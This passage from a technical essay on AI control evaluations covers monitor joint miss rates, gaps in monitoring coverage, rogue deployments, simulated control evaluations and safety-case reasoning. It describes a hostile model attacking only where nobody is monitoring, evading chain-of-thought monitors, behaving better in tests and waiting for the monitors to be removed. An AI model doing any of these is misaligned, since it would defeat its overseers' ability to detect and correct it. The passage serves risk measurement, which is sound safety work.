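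Differences between firewall and login attacks explain only a little of the excess. If the misses were independent within each type, the joint miss rate would be about 1.2%. Most of the dependence must come from something else that makes particular attacks hard for both monitors. The evaluators could look for the cause by reading the 22 transcripts that both monitors missed, but they don't need to know the cause to use the joint miss rate.

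The evaluators can score saved transcripts only if the monitors don't affect what happens during the task. If a monitor can block an action, for instance, the simulated model might try something else, so the evaluators would have to run the attacks with all the safeguards in place. In either case, the red team should design its attacks against the whole set of monitors. Attacks designed against only one monitor may seldom get past the others, which would make the monitors look more independent than they would be against a model that tried to avoid them all.

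When joint misses are very rare, measuring their rate by counting them takes a very large number of attacks. If five monitors each missed 10% of attacks independently, all five would miss only one in 100,000. To show by counting that the rate is no higher than that, the evaluators would need about 300,000 attacks without a joint miss. If they ran 400 attacks and saw no joint misses, they could report an upper bound of 0.75% with equal weights, or 1.1% with the weights in the example, however many monitors they used. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for software that must almost never fail. They argue that engineers cannot justify independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

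Sometimes evaluators have only separate results for each monitor, perhaps because different teams tested the monitors on different attacks. They can still bound the joint miss rate without assuming independence, since the monitors cannot jointly miss more attacks than the best of them misses alone. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, their joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If evaluators test three monitors in pairs and each pair jointly misses 3.7% of attacks, then all three miss the same attack at most 3.7% of the time. For the attack with three stages, separate pass rates of 20% show only that at most 20% of attacks succeed.

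These bounds may be much higher than the product of the two miss rates. In Griffin and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the two monitors ended up missing 20.8% and 20.4% of attacks. If they failed independently, about 4.2% of attacks would get past both, but the separate rates are consistent with any share up to 20.4%. Both monitors scored the same attacks, so anyone with the individual results could count how many got past both.

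## Applying the estimate to a real deployment

Every rate in the worked example, including the joint miss rates, comes from a proxy environment. To apply those rates to a real deployment, the developer needs to know which tasks the model will receive, which systems it can reach while doing them, and which of its copies the monitors cover. Records of past work help with all three, but the estimate is for future work, which may differ.

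### How well the task mix is known

The weights of 1.5 and 0.5 assume that login tasks make up a quarter of the suitable tasks, meaning those that fit the attack policy's rule. That share is itself an estimate. The company's records of a million tasks contain only 100 suitable ones, 25 of them login tasks. If future tasks come from the same distribution, the share has a standard error of:

√(0.25 × 0.75/100) = 4.3 percentage points

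When the share is near 25%, each extra percentage point adds about 0.29 points to the risk, so uncertainty about the mix contributes a standard error of about 1.2 points. Combining this with the 1.9 points from the attack runs gives 2.3 points, and the 95% interval widens from 6.3–13.7% to 5.6–14.4%. The evaluators would need longer records to reduce the error from the mix, because running more attacks would not affect it.

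A change in the company's work could have a larger effect. If a reorganisation tripled the number of login tasks to 75, half of the suitable tasks would involve logins, and the risk would be 18.2%. The evaluators could calculate this from the existing runs if the new login tasks resembled the old ones. If the company had replaced its login system, the new tasks would probably be different, and the evaluators would have to test attacks on the new system.

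### Agents that nobody monitors

The estimate also assumes that every attack faces the safeguards. Let g be the share of attacks that happen under monitoring, and h the probability that an attack succeeds when nobody is monitoring. An unmonitored attack can succeed or fail silently, but the safeguards cannot catch it. The risk over a long deployment becomes:

(gs + (1 − g)h)/(gs + (1 − g)h + gc)

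In the earlier breakdown of 100 attacks, 5 succeeded undetected and another 15 completed the side task but were flagged. Without a monitor, all 20 would have caused the harm, so h is 0.20. The table compares a model that attacks every suitable task with one that can tell where nobody is monitoring and attacks only there.

| Suitable tasks monitored | Risk if the model attacks all of them | Risk if it attacks only unmonitored ones |
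|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 99 of 100 | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| 95 of 100 | 11.9% | 67.2% |
| 90 of 100 | 13.8% | 89.3% |

A small gap in coverage therefore matters a great deal if the model can find it, but little otherwise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring that covers most internal and external deployment settings, and all internal deployments that use tools. Prioritizing tool use is sensible, because a model without tools has fewer ways to do damage. But to use the formula, an evaluator would need the share of suitable tasks in the unmonitored settings, and "most" is consistent with every row of the table.

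Coverage can also fall during a deployment if an agent starts copies of itself outside the monitored system. METR studied this possibility, which it calls a rogue deployment, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A catch rate measured on monitored tasks would not apply to such copies.

### The design basis

Evaluators can state these conditions in a design basis, which defines the range within which the estimate holds. If the deployment moves outside that range, they have to redo the estimate. The NRC's design basis threat for nuclear plants describes the attacker, but the design basis for a control evaluation also needs to describe the work, the systems and the safeguards.

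Suppose the developer of the example deployment decides to accept a risk of up to 15%, assuming the model attacks every suitable task. The table shows how far each condition could change on its own before the risk exceeded that limit.

| Condition | Value behind the 10% estimate | Limit for a risk of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Login tasks as a share of suitable tasks | 25% | 41% |
| Suitable tasks under monitoring | 100% | 88% |
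| Catch rate, if the lost catches fail silently | 45% | 29% |
| Attacks under way at the same time | 1 | 2 |

These limits do not hold in combination. If the login share rose to 41% and monitoring fell to 88% of suitable tasks, the risk would be about 20%, assuming unmonitored attacks still succeeded a fifth of the time. The developer would have to set tighter limits, or recalculate the risk whenever any condition changed.

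Some conditions do not vary by degree. If the developer gives the model a new tool, changes the monitor or installs a new version of the model, the evaluators have no measured rates for the new arrangement. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads the model's written reasoning. A developer who kept the same monitor could not assume that the catch rate measured with the older model still held.

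The developer also has to notice when a condition has changed. With about 50 audits a day, the count would normally vary by about 7, so a rise to 80 would quickly make it clear that the honest work had changed. Changes in the mix of suitable tasks are much harder to detect because those tasks are rare. Twenty days of work would contain about five login tasks. If the evaluators counted ten, the rate might have doubled, but a count that high would also occur by chance about 3% of the time. Staff who plan changes to the login system could warn the evaluators much earlier than the evaluators could detect a change from the counts.

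### Simulating the deployment's own systems

Even with the right tasks, a test can give the wrong rates if its environment differs from the real deployment, because the code and services around a task affect whether an attack works and what traces it leaves. A full copy of a company's systems would solve this but may be too expensive to build, especially if the model's work depends on many outside services.

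Olmo and colleagues tested a substitute that takes fewer resources, called a simulated control evaluation. The attacker model receives a main task and a harmful side task and issues commands as usual, but the commands never run. Instead, a second language model, the simulator, writes the response each command would probably have produced, using a record of honest work on the same main task and a copy of the environment's files. Monitors score the finished transcript, and a success judge, also a language model, estimates the probability that the side task succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol served as both attacker and judge, and GPT-6 Astra was the simulator.

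To check the simulation, the researchers had to carry out the attacks as well as simulate them, so they used LinuxArena in place of a real deployment. They assembled 1,000 pairs of main and side tasks, balanced across ten environments, and ran each pair twice in simulation and twice for real. Five monitors scored the transcripts. For comparison, the researchers carried out 1,000 attacks in BashArena, a separate test setting, with the same attacker and monitors.

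At an audit budget of 5%, the simulation predicted safety in LinuxArena with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 points when the prediction was based on BashArena attacks. Safety is again one minus the catastrophe risk, if every detection counts as a catch. Olmo and colleagues calculated the error separately for each monitor, so an overestimate for one could not cancel an underestimate for another. Fewer than 50 simulated attacks gave a better prediction than the full set of BashArena attacks.

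The simulation also located many of the weak spots, which a model might target. Safety varied widely between categories of side task, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points, but the simulation's systematic error for these categories was only 4.6 points. The simulation was less accurate between environments, where it accounted for 78% of the variance in safety.

The simulation was less accurate for particular methods of attack. Olmo and colleagues sorted the attacks into 49 groups by method, and the share that succeeded undetected when actually carried out ranged from 0% to 57%. A prediction based on BashArena was 30% for most groups. The simulation matched the differences between groups better, but it gave a rate of 0% for one group whose real rate was 35%, and 52% for another whose real rate was 0%. Each of those two groups contained at most 11 attacks in either kind of test, so chance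 probably explains part of the mismatch. Overall, 10% of the real undetected successes used methods that never succeeded undetected in a simulated evaluation of the same size.

In the running example, a typical error of 3.6 points would give a 95% interval of about 3–17% around the 10% estimate. With an error of 10.1 points, the interval would run from zero to about 30%. Either interval is too wide for a developer who wants to show that the risk is below 1%.

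These errors may be larger in a real deployment, because they were measured in a single test setting, LinuxArena. The 3.6 points measure how well simulated LinuxArena predicts real LinuxArena, and nobody has carried out the corresponding attacks inside a working company. Olmo and colleagues also tried the simulator on recorded sessions from agents at their own workplace, Redwood Research. When another model tried to tell recorded continuations from simulated ones, it was wrong 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the sessions contained no attacks, so they could not test the predictions of safety.

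The audit budget was also 5%, compared with 0.5% in the running example. The researchers set the thresholds using about 1,000 honest transcripts. A 0.5% budget would correspond to only about five of them, so the thresholds would be much less certain.

Simulation can also introduce errors of its own. A red team that practises against the simulator may find attacks that exploit the simulator's mistakes and would fail on real servers. The simulator also has to be trustworthy, because a hostile one could hide successful attacks and make the safeguards look more effective than they are. The researchers tried to improve realism by having the simulator criticise its own responses. The transcripts became harder to distinguish from real ones, but the predictions got worse, apparently because the simulator invented plausible network problems.

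### When the success judge is wrong

A program can check whether the side task succeeded in an executed attack, but a simulated attack has no server to inspect, so the judge has to decide from the transcript. Olmo and colleagues tested the judge on executed attacks, whose outcomes they knew. It ranked successes above failures very reliably, but it overestimated the average success rate by 3.7 percentage points, and overestimated the rate in nine of the ten environments.

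Yet the final success rates matched almost exactly. The judge estimated 25.4% for simulated attacks, and the real rate was 25.5%. If the judge overestimated the success of simulated attacks to the same degree, their correct success rate was about 21.7%, which would mean that the simulator made attacks somewhat too difficult. The two errors would then have cancelled, which might not happen in another deployment.

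Some individual errors are also much larger than the average. Five of the 92 side tasks accounted for about half of the total squared error in success rates, though this figure doesn't describe errors in the safety estimates. If one of those five tasks resembles the harm a developer fears most, the simulated success rate for that harm may be badly wrong even though the average error is small. The evaluators could build a working copy of just that part of the system and check the simulated results against it.

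The judge's mistakes affect the estimated catastrophe risk only when they concern unflagged attacks, because a flagged attack counts as caught whether or not it succeeded. In the running example, 55 of every 100 attacks go unflagged. If the judge wrongly counted an extra 3.7 successes per 100 attacks, spread evenly over flagged and unflagged attacks, about two would fall among the unflagged. The measured s would then be 7% instead of 5%, and the estimated risk would be 13.5% instead of 10%.

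The same mistake is far more serious when successes are rare. Suppose the true s is 0.5%, so the true risk is 1.1%. Two false successes per 100 attacks would raise the measured s to 2.5% and the risk to 5.3%. Simulating more attacks would not help, because the judge would keep making the same mistake. People could read every transcript that the judge counted as an undetected success and remove the false ones. They would also need to read a sample of the supposed failures, because missed successes make the estimate too low.

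### From a measured rate to a safety case

Simulation and a careful design basis address whether the test resembles the deployment. That is one part of the argument that Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), set out for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. The developer wants to show that the agent won't send sensitive information out. The evidence comes from a control evaluation in which the red team's models try to steal data. To get from that result to a claim about the deployment, the developer has to defend three claims:

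- **Elicitation:** The red team has adequately brought out the model's ability to steal data.
- **Transfer:** The safeguards work at least as well in the deployment as in the test.
- **Extrapolation:** The developer has predicted the probability of theft in the deployment conservatively from the measured performance.

Elicitation connects the red team's success rate to the best the model could do in the same test. Griffin and colleagues' results show that the red team's success rate can depend heavily on how it produces its attacks. Transfer connects the test to the deployment, and it fails if the monitors don't cover some agents or if reviewers are slower than they were in the evaluation. Extrapolation turns the rates for single attacks into a risk for the whole period. The weights, the upper bounds, the formula s/(s + c) and the assumptions about which tasks the model attacks are all part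 of extrapolation.

The developer needs all three claims. Suppose reviewers of the safety case give each one a 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 6%, however the claims are related. If the reviewers treat 14% as a firm upper limit on the risk when the claims hold, and assume the worst when any of them fails, the overall limit is:

0.94 × 14% + 0.06 × 100% = 19.2%

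If the evaluation had found no undetected successes and bounded the risk at 1.6%, the same calculation would give 7.5%, and four-fifths of that would come from doubts about the argument. The developer would then gain more from checking whether the test resembles the deployment than from running thousands more attacks. Assuming that catastrophe is certain whenever a claim fails is deliberately pessimistic, but a milder assumption would require evidence about how badly the claim could fail.

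### What developers and METR publish

Besides control-style tests, developers' safety documents contain other measurements, which inform different parts of the calculation.

The GPT-6.2 card assesses capabilities against thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement. These findings help show whether a model could carry out an attack, but they don't measure how often the attack would get past a monitor. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the GPT-6.2 cards also describe tests of whether the models bypass restrictions, mislead users, exceed their permissions or follow unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests measure how likely the models are to misbehave, whereas a control evaluation fixes that in advance.

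The number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have misbehaved half as often, which would make it safer, or it may have misbehaved equally often while the monitor caught half as much, which would mean a higher risk of catastrophe. To tell which happened, OpenAI would need the monitor's miss rate on known attacks by each model.

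METR's Frontier Risk Report covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. In the decomposition by Balesni and colleagues, ability and motive correspond to the probabilities that a model can scheme and that it will. METR's conclusion is a reason not to set either probability close to zero, though "plausibly" could describe a wide range of values.

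Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also states its conclusion in words rather than as a number. In the section that METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development is very low. This is a different threat from an attack during ordinary work. Readers also have to guess the number, since one person might call 1% very low and another only 0.01%.

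| Published evidence | Kind of result | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability assessments | Thresholds met | Whether the model could attack |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | Behaviour in tests | Whether it would attack |
| OpenAI's Codex simulation | Number of flags | Misbehaviour and detection combined |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Judgement in words | Ability and motive |
| Anthropic's risk report, reviewed by METR | Judgement in words | Overall risk from a different threat |

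None of these results is a catastrophe risk as defined by s/(s + c). A developer could publish one by also reporting the audit budget, the design basis, and s and c for each attack policy. Outsiders could then recalculate the risk for a different mix of tasks or lower coverage.

### From a conditional risk to an overall one

The last step multiplies the conditional risk by the probability that the model would attack. With the earlier figures, a 20% chance of attack and a 10% risk if it does give an overall risk of 2%. The 20% is illustrative, and the chance of attack is harder to estimate than the conditional risk. OpenAI has found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. That is reassuring for those models, but it also shows that behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in deployment,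 and a hostile model would have reason to respect warnings more often in tests. If the developer could say only that the chance of attack was between 5% and 50%, the overall risk would lie between 0.3% and 7%, using 6–14% for the conditional risk. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether the model would attack, which a control evaluation cannot reduce.

The two factors must also describe the same kind of attacker. The 20% might consist of a 15% chance that the model follows the 75/25 policy and a 5% chance that it attacks only login tasks. The overall risk would then be:

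0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 43.8% = 3.7%

The more selective attacker is a third as likely as the other, but it accounts for more than half of the risk. A developer who multiplied the full 20% by the 10% measured for the 75/25 policy would miss this.

The 2% risk applies to one deployment. Suppose five companies use the same model with their own safeguards and do not tell each other when they catch an attack. If the model is hostile, it is hostile in all five deployments, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.20 × (1 − 0.9^5) = 8.2%. If a catch at one company led all five to withdraw the model, and attacks at different companies did not overlap, the total risk would again be 2%.

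A long deployment without a catch would lower the 20% probability that the model is hostile. Under the original assumptions, there was a 2% chance that the model was hostile and succeeded before any catch, and an 80% chance that it was honest. If the million tasks end without a catch, the probability that the model is hostile falls to 0.02/0.82 = 2.4%, but in those cases the harm has already happened. If the harm would be obvious by then and nobody has found any, the probability falls almost to zero. This update holds only if a hostile model would have followed the assumed attack policy, because a model waiting for the developer to remove the monitors would also go uncaught.
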